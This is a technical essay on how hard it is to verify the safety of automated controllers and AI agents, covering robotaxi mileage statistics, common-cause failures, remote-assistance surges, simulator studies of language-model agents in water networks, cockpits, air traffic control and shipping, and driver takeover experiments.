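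More recent fatality rates change the requirement slightly. *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to about 294 million miles. But the first half of a year tends to be safer than the second. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for the whole of 2025, which would require about 272 million miles.

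Waymo reported in February 2026 that its 3,000 cars were driving more than four million miles a week. At that pace, they would cover 294 million miles in about 17 months. One company can now drive the mileage that looked impossible in 2016, but only after release, with the public as passengers and bystanders.

A death during the test, whoever caused it, raises the required distance from 3/r to about 4.7/r, or 465 million miles at the 2026 rate. Even a test without deaths would show only that the fleet is no worse than average, and showing that it is ten times safer would take ten times the distance.

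The average death rate per mile for human drivers is a doubtful benchmark for a taxi because it includes motorcycles, whose rate Kalra and Paddock put at about 20 times the overall one. Leaving motorcycles out lowers the human rate and makes the test longer.

The RAND calculation's most questionable assumption is that the system and the way people use it stay the same throughout. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the calculation but notes this assumption. A company that updates its software every few weeks, or moves from dry Phoenix to snowy Denver, has to argue that its old miles still count as evidence of safety. RLTune, the water-plant controller that keeps learning in service, would break the assumption continuously.

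Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's February 2026 fleet would need about 42 years to drive that far. The 20,000 cars that Waymo reportedly plans to have by the end of 2027 would need a little over six years, if each drove as far per year as the present ones.

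Less severe outcomes are much easier to measure. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers had 77 police-reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same test would need about four million injury-free miles, which Waymo drives in roughly a week. Drivers don't report every injury, and allowing for the unreported ones raises the human rate to about 103, which makes it easier for a driverless fleet to look good. Injuries are the more practical measure for service statistics, provided that they are counted the same way for human drivers and driverless fleets.

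### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's safety target is far too strict for such tests to verify. To show fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, engineers would need three billion hours without one, according to the 3/r rule. A thousand aircraft flying nonstop would take about 340 years to log those hours.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through this problem at NASA for ordinary hand-written programs. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or one per ten billion hours. A program that just met it would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, and one failure would still be too few for a sound estimate.

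Developers who fix each fault as they find it and project the improvement forward can still need an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to data from an earlier experiment, in which removing six bugs had cut one program's failure probability to 0.00077 per input. On the fitted trend, developers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of running the program, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before.

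Slow systems are an exception, which matters for water utilities. A flight-control program might receive ten inputs a second, and each is another chance to fail. If a program gets only one input a day and testers can run each case in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. The daily alum dose at the Durham plant might be suitable for this kind of testing, but testers would need cases that resemble the plant's real days and a quick way to tell a right dose from a wrong one.

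Researchers disagree on how pessimistic to be about measuring software reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. He accepts that this won't be practical everywhere, but warns that those who simply follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where it is. The two views are compatible, since a modest claim can be useful. About 30,000 successful trials are enough to support a claim that a backup fails only once in 10,000 demands, and a float switch can go through that many on a test bench.

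### What simulation and near misses can add

Simulation helps most when the dangerous situation is rare but engineers know what it looks like. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked lorry once in every 100,000 miles. A fleet would have to drive a billion miles to meet 10,000 such pedestrians, but a simulator can produce them in an afternoon. If the software avoids all 10,000, then by the 3/r rule its chance of a collision in this situation is below 3 in 10,000. Multiplying that by how often the situation occurs gives fewer than 0.3 collisions per 100 million miles from this cause.

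The result depends on how often the situation occurs on real roads and on whether the simulated pedestrian, lorry and camera behave enough like real ones. Both need evidence from outside the simulator. If low sun on a wet road hides one real pedestrian in a thousand from the cameras, and the simulator has no low sun, the true risk may be more than three times the calculated ceiling. More simulated runs would lower the ceiling but would not correct this error, because they would also lack low sun.

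The method also covers only the scenarios on the engineers' list. When they sum the risk over 500 scenarios, any they left out count as zero risk. Real driving, or a year of running a real waterworks, remains the main way to find the missing scenarios.

Near misses are more common than crashes, so they provide more data from real service. If a fleet has 1,000 near collisions for every fatal crash (another invented figure), testers could measure the rate of near collisions with a thousandth of the driving, about 294,000 miles instead of 294 million. To estimate deaths from that rate, they have to assume that the ratio holds for this software, and a ratio taken from human drivers may not. People who follow too closely have many near misses before they crash, but software might keep a perfect distance for years and then, without any earlier near miss, hit an overturned lorry it failed to recognize.

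Kalra and Paddock called for new methods of this sort, but expected some uncertainty to remain. They wanted regulations that could change as evidence accumulated. Strigini's defence of their result also allows for such methods, because it concerns a developer whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident. A developer who also has an accurate simulator and a well-understood backup can make a stronger claim.

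### Backups that fail together

Engineers reach very low failure rates by combining parts that are each only fairly reliable. Suppose a plant has two shutdown channels, and each fails once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same demand with a probability of

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

Suppose 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply or the same mistake in both programs. The shared cause alone then disables both channels once in a million demands (10,000 × 100). The pair fails about a hundred times as often as the first calculation suggested, even though 99% of each channel's failures are still independent.

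A third channel would barely help. If the channels failed independently, all three would fail together only once in a trillion demands, but if the shared cause disables all three, the plant still loses its protection about once in a million demands. The money is better spent on making the channels differ. In the tank, a float switch that mechanically cuts the pump's power would not share a software error with the level sensor and the PLC, though ice could still stop both the switch and the sensor.

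The 1% is an assumption, and it is very hard to measure. Butler and Finelli give the example of two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both programs should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers might take that result as proof of independence.

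For software, the assumption of independence has failed a direct test. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of them. Two independent versions with that failure rate would both fail on about one input in two million. The versions failed together so much more often than independence predicted that the researchers could reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

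Others have disputed the experiment's credibility, but further experiments also found that versions fail together. All of them used hand-written programs that failed often enough to study, so they cannot rule out that very reliable versions fail together too.

Two learned models may well have the same problem, because training them on the same recordings leaves both with the same gaps. Copies of one model are the extreme case, because they share every design fault. A robotaxi fleet consists of such copies, so if one car mishandles a condition, every other car that encounters it the same evening can mishandle it too. Investigators have documented such cases, and they are directly relevant to how many people a company needs in its control room.

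### When many vehicles ask for help at once

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 3,000 vehicles each send a request for help once every five hours, and each request takes one person 30 seconds to handle. That makes 600 requests an hour, or ten a minute, and keeps five people busy on average.

Requests don't arrive evenly, so the company needs some spare staff. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) describes a suitable model, in which a shared team of supervisors handles requests that arrive at random and independently of one another. A request that arrives when everyone is busy counts as a failure. Under this model, with the invented figures, eleven people are enough to keep such failures below 1%. A later study, *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024), gets the rate and length of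 requests from a traffic simulation based on real data.

Now suppose the street lights and traffic signals go out, and half the fleet requests help within ten minutes. These 1,500 requests would take 750 minutes to answer, so the company would need 75 people to keep up. The eleven on duty can answer 22 requests a minute, but 150 arrive each minute. They would take 68 minutes to work through the queue, and the last car to send a request would wait almost an hour in the road.

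Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide in February 2026 for its 3,000 vehicles, far more than eleven. They could almost keep up with the invented surge if each request still took 30 seconds. If the blocked streets made each request take two minutes, Waymo would need 300 people to keep up, and 70 would take about 43 minutes to clear the queue.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so many cars requested confirmation at dark traffic signals during San Francisco's power cut that replies were late, and the delays added to the congestion. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car as a separate case. The queueing calculation doesn't account for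 cars blocking each other, so it probably understates the time needed.

The mismatch would be similar for a whole country. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. The estimate assumes one five-minute request for every 397 hours of driving. In the paper's emergency scenario, 147,000 vehicles would need help at once, nearly eight for every operator.

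A company could try to serve more cars with the same staff by having each person handle several at once. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways of guiding automated vehicles past road works. Remote operators in the experiment coped with several requests, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. However, they were alert and rested, and an assistant in the sixth hour of a citywide power cut may not be.

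A better remedy is to reduce the number of requests the cars send. If they can treat dark signals as four-way stops without confirmation from the control room, they won't cause a surge of requests there. But the remaining requests will involve situations the engineers could not work out how to automate.

### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, even though designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble. Designers also leave the operator the tasks they cannot automate. The person they considered too unreliable for routine work therefore has to handle the abnormal cases, often as an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support.

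Taking over a plant by hand requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of watching the automation, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner again. Operators usually take over when something is wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than they did for normal operation.

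The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has not been controlling the process lacks this knowledge and needs time to gain it. In the chlorine example, the alarm at 2 mg/L left 35 minutes, so half an hour of orientation would use up most of that time. When two aircraft are 20 seconds apart, there is no time for orientation.

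Watching for trouble is also difficult. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source where little happens. An alarm can detect trouble instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Having operators log readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

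When the computer decides faster than a person can, or weighs more factors, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the owner installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should overrule it. Bainbridge raised this objection about computers that followed specified rules. It has probably become stronger with learned controllers, because the operator cannot compare their decisions with a written rule.

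Automation can also hide a developing fault. A controller that keeps a tank at 3 metres will speed up the pump to compensate for a growing leak, so the level looks normal until the pump reaches full speed. The operator then takes over a plant with no spare pumping capacity. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" and to monitor unusual changes in their own control actions. For the tank, this could mean an alarm on pump speed as well as water level.

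Her other remedies take time or money. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process generally behaves, but teaching fast reactions requires an accurate one. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general ways of solving problems. She also saw a contradiction in training people to follow procedures and then relying on them to think for themselves when the procedures don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point by arguing that engineers treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, although procedures, training and automation would rarely succeed without it.

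Bainbridge cited studies to support her argument but did not report an experiment of her own. Her examples came mainly from process plants, with some from flight decks. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues used case studies from three fields to identify where the problems persist in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012). Experimenters have also tested parts of Bainbridge's argument on supervisors of automated systems.

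Bainbridge's description fits some modern jobs better than others. The night operator of a well-automated waterworks has something close to the job she called "very boring but very responsible". Waymo's remote assistants differ because they answer requests and do not watch any vehicle continuously. In the invented example, eleven people sharing 600 requests an hour would each handle about 55, which is plenty of practice. Bainbridge allowed for this, noting that operators who deal with frequent alarms gain experience as part of their normal work.

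Assistants will get less of that practice if better software reduces the number of requests per car faster than the fleet grows. The remaining requests would be rarer and harder, and fewer assistants would have seen anything like them. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. On that view, cutting the training budget as the cars improve could be a mistake.

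## Simulation and test-rig studies of learned controllers and language-model agents

Researchers can give software full control of a simulated water network, aircraft or ship and count how often it fails. Language-model agents still fail too often in such tests to work without supervision. The best of 12 agents in one test handled 73% of simulated cockpit emergencies correctly. Purpose-built learned controllers do better, but in a study of drone traffic they still failed on just over 1% of flights. All the studies below used simulators, not physical test rigs.

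### A language model that sets goals for a water network

*WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) splits control of a simulated water network between a language-model agent and a small neural network. The language model, ChatGPT-4o by default, reads past examples and a description of events in a district, such as a dining promotion or a sports match, and forecasts demand for the next two, four or six hours. The forecast uses a five-step scale because language models are poor at producing exact quantities. The neural network combines the forecast with current pressures to set pump speeds and valve positions. EPANET, the US Environmental Protection Agency's hydraulic simulator, calculates the resulting pressures and flows, and the cycle repeats every simulated hour.

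Wen and colleagues did not let the language model control the pumps because it might produce settings that are physically impossible or break the network's limits, and because language models often produce mediocre solutions to optimization problems. They also considered it too slow for real-time control. Speed matters little in their own test, where the pumps change once an hour, but it would matter in a network that needed a response within seconds.

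The researchers trained the neural network by nudging its parameters at random, simulating the water network with each nudge and with its opposite, and moving the parameters in the direction that gave the lower loss. The loss combines the deviation from a target pressure of 60 pounds per square inch (psi), the energy used, and a penalty for pressures below 20 or above 100 psi. The simulated water network, a standard EPANET example, has 92 points where customers draw water. The researchers trained on the first 70% of 123 days of hourly demand and tested on the rest, measuring pressure at 13 points. The baselines were EPANET's built-in rules and a similar neural network that received no forecast.

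| Controller | Pressure above 100 psi | Pressure below 20 psi | Energy (MWh per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaterAdmin, six-hour forecast | 7.57% | 14.95% | 0.85 |
| WaterAdmin, two-hour forecast | 12.99% | 20.46% | 2.03 |
| Neural network, no forecast | 19.56% | 17.73% | 2.96 |
| EPANET's rules | 93.49% | 3.09% | 30.01 |

With a six-hour forecast, WaterAdmin used the least energy and kept pressures closest to the target. However, pressure fell below the minimum almost five times as often as under the fixed rules, and low pressure is a greater public health concern than high pressure because contaminants can enter pipes through leaks. The fixed rules are also a weak baseline because pressure under them exceeded the maximum more than 93% of the time, so the 97% energy saving is a poor guide to what a well-run utility could expect. Part of any saving may also come from delivering less water,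 since customers in this simulation get their full demand only at 60 psi and about 58% of it at 20 psi.

It is hard to tell how much the language model contributed. Another language model wrote the event descriptions from the actual demand levels, so the descriptions partly revealed the demand. A real events calendar would be less informative. Comparing the results with a neural network that had no forecast does not help either, because an ordinary statistical forecast might have improved that network just as much. Wen and colleagues also trained the six-hour version with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) 25 times as high, for the same number of passes through the data, which may explain part of the gap. They report that version's energy use as 0.85 in the main comparison and 0.34 in a later comparison between language models, without explaining the difference.

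*AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (Fasha, Al-Maayta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a language-model agent for water utilities in Jordan, which earn nothing from about half the water they produce. The agent would be able to close valves and change pump speeds, with an operator approving critical actions, but the team has not built this part. The prototype simulates a district of Amman with 1,164 junctions and one burst pipe that loses 30.1 litres a second. Ordinary Python code compares the flows before and after the burst and flags 15 pipes near it. The language model only turns these findings into a report.

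The leak detection test was easy because the code had the exact simulated flow in every pipe and flagged any change above 1 litre a second. The leak was equal to a fifth of the district's normal demand, but the largest change in any pipe was 10.5%. The team suggests an alarm threshold of 25% as an example for a live network, which would have missed this leak.

### Filters, rate limits and reserve controllers

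WaterAdmin's training penalizes low pressure but does not rule it out. As with the penalty λ in the tank example, the controller can let pressure fall too low if that saves enough elsewhere. To prevent this, engineers have to put a safeguard between the controller and the pump.

One option is a safety filter, which checks each command against a model of the plant and replaces any that could lead to trouble. Suppose the tank now has a variable-speed pump that delivers u cubic metres an hour, anywhere from 0 to 200. The town draws between 50 and 150, and the level h must stay between 2 and 4.5 metres. The filter checks the command every six minutes. In that time, the level can rise by at most (u − 50)/1000 metres and fall by at most (150 − u)/1000. The filter therefore passes a command only if

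150 − 1000(h − 2) ≤ u ≤ 50 + 1000(4.5 − h)

and otherwise substitutes the nearest value that meets this condition. At 4.4 metres, for example, it cuts a request for 200 to 150. The pump can always deliver between 50 and 150, so there is always a permitted command. A tank that starts within the band therefore stays there, however bad the controller is.

But this guarantee holds only if the model of the plant is accurate. If firefighters open hydrants and raise the draw to 250, the level falls half a metre an hour even with the pump at full speed. A stuck level sensor can make the filter fail, as it does the fixed rule, even though every command passes the check. A six-minute-old reading could be up to 15 centimetres too low, so engineers would have to lower the upper limit by that much.

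The behaviour of a single tank can be worked out by hand. In a network like the one in WaterAdmin, each pressure depends on every pump, valve and customer, so a filter would need a much larger model. The filter's guarantee would hold only if engineers could bound that model's error.

A rate limit restricts how fast a command can change. It needs almost no model of the plant and protects pipes from sudden surges, but it cannot keep the tank from overflowing, because a pump can still reach the wrong speed slowly. It can also weaken the filter described above, which assumes that the pump responds at once. If the pump's flow can change by only 20 cubic metres an hour each minute, reducing it from 200 to 50 takes seven and a half minutes, and the tank can rise another 9 centimetres in that time. Engineers who add a rate limit therefore have to recalculate the filter.

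The third design keeps a simpler controller in reserve. A monitor lets the learned controller run the plant and switches to the reserve before the situation becomes unrecoverable. Engineers then need to prove only that the monitor and the reserve work, which is much easier than proving that a neural network does. The timing of the handover is critical. If a ship needs a mile to stop, a reserve controller that stops it must take over more than a mile from the rocks, allowing for the current and the cargo, and the ship must be safe once it has stopped. The monitor also needs its own trustworthy sensors, or it may miss the moment to hand over.

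### Air traffic control and cockpit emergencies

Air traffic controllers learn to aim for instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, whatever the wind and however slowly a pilot responds. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, tested two programs against this standard, using a course for trainees at NATS, the British air traffic control company. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient routes by optimization, so neither is a learned controller.

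Each program controlled three half-hour exercises while an instructor watched. Both kept aircraft at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart throughout but failed on safety. Hawk, for example, gave one unsafe instruction and failed six times to ensure separation, although no aircraft came too close. After revisions, it passed on controlling, planning and coordination in August 2025 but failed on safety again.

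Neither program had a loss of separation, so a simulation study that counted only such losses would have given both a perfect score. By the 3/r rule, however, 90 minutes without a loss shows only that the rate is below two an hour. The instructors could learn more from the same 90 minutes because they judged how the programs kept aircraft apart. Their judgement was fairly consistent. At least seven instructors graded each of 19 recorded exercises, and they agreed with one another about as well on the programs as on human trainees.

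*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language-model agents on 73 simulated emergencies in two types of light aircraft. The agent reads the instruments and sets the switches, while a pilot does the flying. An attempt succeeds only if the agent meets every goal taken from the aircraft's handbook and breaks no safety rule. Each agent attempted each emergency three times. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, succeeding in 72.6% of its attempts and breaking no safety rule in 97.3%. In two-thirds of the failed attempts across all 12 agents, the agent achieved the critical goals, such as restarting an engine, but left other required steps undone.

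GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on all three attempts in 53.4% of tasks. Given its average success rate of 72.6%, that figure would have been about 38% (0.726³) if its failures had been spread at random, so they cluster in particular tasks. Taking a majority vote over several runs would therefore help less than expected from its average score.

Checking one language model with another may not help much, because different models can make the same mistakes. Yuan and colleagues examined four models closely and found that they often gave the same mistaken reasons, which were sensible in general but contradicted the handbook for that aircraft. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 40% of the time on the tasks where these mistakes were concentrated, compared with 80% on a comparison group. Shared mistakes like these are common-cause failures, the kind that undermine backup systems. The agents had no handbook or checklist,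 which might have prevented some of the mistakes.

### Small errors in a closed loop

Software can do well on single decisions and still fail when each decision affects the situations it faces next. Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, trained a small language model to keep delivery drones apart by choosing whether each should speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The training examples came from a hand-written set of rules. On new examples, the model's choice matched the rules 88% of the time. The team then had it control ten drones among 15 to 20 others that followed the rules, in three traffic scenarios with ten runs each. Only 52% to 77% of the model's drones, depending on the scenario, finished without a near mid-air collision, compared with 5% to 20% before training.

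Sharifi and colleagues did not report results for the hand-written rules controlling every drone, so it is unclear whether the language model offers any advantage over the rules it imitates.

*Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) compares controllers trained by reinforcement learning with a rule-based method. When two fleets flew different types of drone, the learned controllers completed 97.75% of missions and had 71.4% fewer near mid-air collisions than the rule-based method. When both fleets flew the same type, the figures were 98.95% and 43.3%. These results are much better than the language model's, though the tests were not identical.

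A language model's earlier replies in a conversation become part of its input, so its mistakes can build up. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller in a transcript of one real flight around San Francisco Bay. They varied the instructions, examples and conversation history, producing 540 conversations of 36 turns each. The models reproduced the form of controllers' speech better than its content. With the most detailed instructions, performance collapsed as errors accumulated. One model began repeating acknowledgements and answered "Roger" when it should have told the pilot to contact the next controller on a new frequency.

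Performance recovered when the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with what the real controller had said. This helps diagnose the problem but would not fix it in service, where no real controller would supply the right replies. The pilot's lines were also fixed in advance, so a wrong instruction could not send the aircraft the wrong way. The study therefore measures how closely the models imitate a controller, not whether they would keep aircraft apart.

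The same distinction matters for driving models. Suppose a model holds a heading half a degree too far to the right at 50 km/h. If developers test it on recorded video, each new frame comes from a car that a human kept in the middle of the lane, so the error never grows. In a closed-loop simulator, the car follows the model's steering, so it drifts 12 centimetres a second and is a metre off course after about eight seconds unless the model corrects itself. A model trained mostly on good human driving may have seen few examples of a car in that position, so it could respond badly when it needs to recover.

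### Ships and the collision regulations

To test a ship controller against the international collision regulations, researchers first have to turn the regulations into rules a computer can check. This is difficult because terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition, as *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) points out. A controller that passes has met the researchers' own numerical definitions, which an experienced officer might dispute.

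Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, formalized three rules for when a ship must give way. If a crossing, head-on or overtaking encounter lasts longer than a set time, the ship must make the required turn within a time limit and be off its collision course within twice that limit. A formula gives each simulated encounter a margin, positive if the ship obeys the rules and negative if it does not. A search program then steers the other ship to make the margin as small as possible, without letting that ship break the rules. Encounters in which the search finds a violation are added to the controller's training set.

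A ship that never meets another cannot break the rules for encounters between ships, so a controller can pass most tests in an almost empty sea. The search avoids this problem by looking for a genuine encounter first and a violation second. Müller and colleagues report that the method makes controllers follow the rules more consistently, but they tested only two ships at a time on the open sea.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a learned adversary to test a collision-avoidance system without access to its code. The adversary steers several ships toward the one under test, and its reward discourages abrupt turns so that the encounters stay plausible. The adversary also worked against another version of the system, so a regulator might be able to repeat the test after each software update.

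Such a search can find failures that random testing would take years to reach, but it does not measure how often they would happen. If the adversary causes collisions in 400 of 1,000 runs (an invented figure), the collision rate in real traffic will not be 40%, because real captains aren't trying to collide. To estimate the real rate, testers would need to know how likely each encounter is at sea. If the search finds no collision, the software may be safe, or the adversary may be too weak to expose its failures. Sitorus and colleagues accept that their method does not prove the software correct.

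### From the simulator to the plant

Simulators often give controllers better information than real equipment would. WaterAdmin's neural network receives the pressures that EPANET has just calculated, whereas real meters drift, freeze and lose their connections. Wen and colleagues could have tested how the controller handles a faulty meter by freezing one pressure reading partway through a run, but they report no such test.

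Simulations can also leave out the effects of delay. In *AeroCopilotBench*, the simulated cockpit changes only when the agent changes a setting, so a fire doesn't spread while the agent deliberates. Sharifi and colleagues found that their language model took about 0.2 seconds to answer for one drone, and that this time grew in proportion to the number of drones. Ten drones would therefore take about two seconds, in which the faster type of drone can travel 90 metres.

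These studies also often leave out unusual weather. Müller and colleagues' ship model has no wind or current, so a controller could pass every test without learning to allow for either. WaterAdmin's demand data cover only 123 days, so they cannot include both a summer heatwave and a winter freeze, though a utility has to supply water through both.

Developers who choose their own test scenarios may favour their own controller without meaning to. Carvell and colleagues reduced this risk by using the training college's examination exercises, which they kept hidden from the programs' developers. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) reports running 1,000 episodes in airspace layouts absent from training and repeating the training three times for each design. The repetition makes it less likely that a good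 result came from one lucky training run.

Carvell and colleagues also checked the simulator by feeding it instructions that trainees had given in earlier exercises and comparing the simulated flight paths with the recorded ones. The average horizontal error was at most 0.26 nautical miles, which is small compared with the required separation of 5 nautical miles. In the worst of the three exercises, 7.9% of aircraft exceeded the error limits, and the team checked those by hand. Because the recordings came from the college's own simulator, the check shows only that the programs faced much the same exercises as the trainees, not that real aircraft would have followed the same paths.

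A water utility could check its model more rigorously by feeding in last year's pump settings and comparing the calculated tank levels with the measured ones. But this would test the model only under the conditions in which operators had kept the plant. If they never let the tank fall below 2 metres, the utility could not tell from the records whether the model is accurate at 1 metre, and a learned controller might let the level fall that far to save 5 euros.

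## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Drivers take about three seconds, on average, to start steering or braking after an automated car signals them to take over. They do worse when they have to realize for themselves that the automation will not handle a situation. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports that 21 of 76 drivers on a test track hit an object while looking at it. There is less evidence on people who supervise ships and process plants, and most of it comes from small groups in simulators.

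### Taking back control of a car

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads or watches a video while the car drives itself. The car then signals that it is reaching its limits, and sensors on the wheel and pedals record the driver's response. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval between this signal and the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate once it reaches two degrees of steering or 10% of the brake pedal's travel.

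*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 91 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because some drivers had no reason to hurry. The slowest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. In another experiment, drivers took 2.07 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds' warning and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. Takeover time therefore reflects how urgent the situation seems as well as how fast a driver can react.

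According to Zhang and colleagues, drivers also respond faster when they aren't holding a device or looking at another task, and when the request is a sound or a vibration rather than only a visual signal. Age had no consistent effect. Dense traffic can slow responses more than a phone conversation does. In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, while talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds.

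An average is a poor basis for setting the warning time because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. In the same experiment, young drivers on the phone in dense traffic took an average of 3.66 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. If their response times followed a normal distribution, about one in 280 of these drivers would need more than the seven seconds of warning they were given. With a lognormal distribution, which is skewed and often fits response times, it would be about one in 60.

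The driver also needs time after the first input to understand the situation and finish the manoeuvre. Across the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended warning time averaged almost nine seconds, six seconds longer than the takeover time. At 120 km/h, the car would have to detect a situation it can't handle nearly 290 metres ahead. But a very early warning can look like a false alarm, and the driver may ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin, which would require reliable predictions from cameras and other sensors in the cabin.

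Results from real roads differ somewhat. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance, which requires the driver to watch the road throughout. They excluded turns, lane changes and stops at traffic signals, which left 6,206. In 65.6% of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver began to do so before the system disengaged. Many drivers evidently saw a reason to act and did not wait for the system to hand over.

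The danger often continued after the driver took control. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) in these cases. In 78.5% of them, it fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. A safety system that switches off as soon as the driver touches the brake could therefore remove help just before the driver needs it most.

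For comparison, Wang and Zhou sampled episodes from the same drives in which the car closed on the one ahead and the assistance stayed on. Takeovers were associated with the car closing faster, relative to the gap, than their model of human braking predicted. The comparison doesn't show how often drivers failed to intervene when they should have, which the test-track experiments measured.

### Failures after a long reliable run

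In three experiments, Victor and colleagues, all at Volvo Cars, had 106 drivers each supervise a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Despite the reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits, 28% of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object.

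The 95% confidence interval for this rate, based on 76 drivers, runs from about 19% to 39%. A driver might reasonably worry less about a bag than about a stationary car, so the figure isn't a direct estimate of the rate of serious crashes. But a camera that checks whether drivers are watching the road would have flagged none of these 21 drivers. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had not understood that they needed to act. They recommend automation that either doesn't rely on the driver or requires the driver to share the driving actively.

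Psychologists call this kind of failure complacency when it happens because someone monitors a system less than they should. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarizes an earlier experiment that varied how often the automation failed. People caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they caught fewer than people who did the task by hand. More reliable automation could therefore fail less often but make supervisors more likely to miss each failure.

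In an invented example, an old controller makes 100 errors a year and its operator misses 20% of them. A new one makes 10, and the operator misses 60%. Uncaught errors fall from 20 a year to 6, so the new controller is still safer. But a safety case based on the old 20% miss rate would predict only 2.

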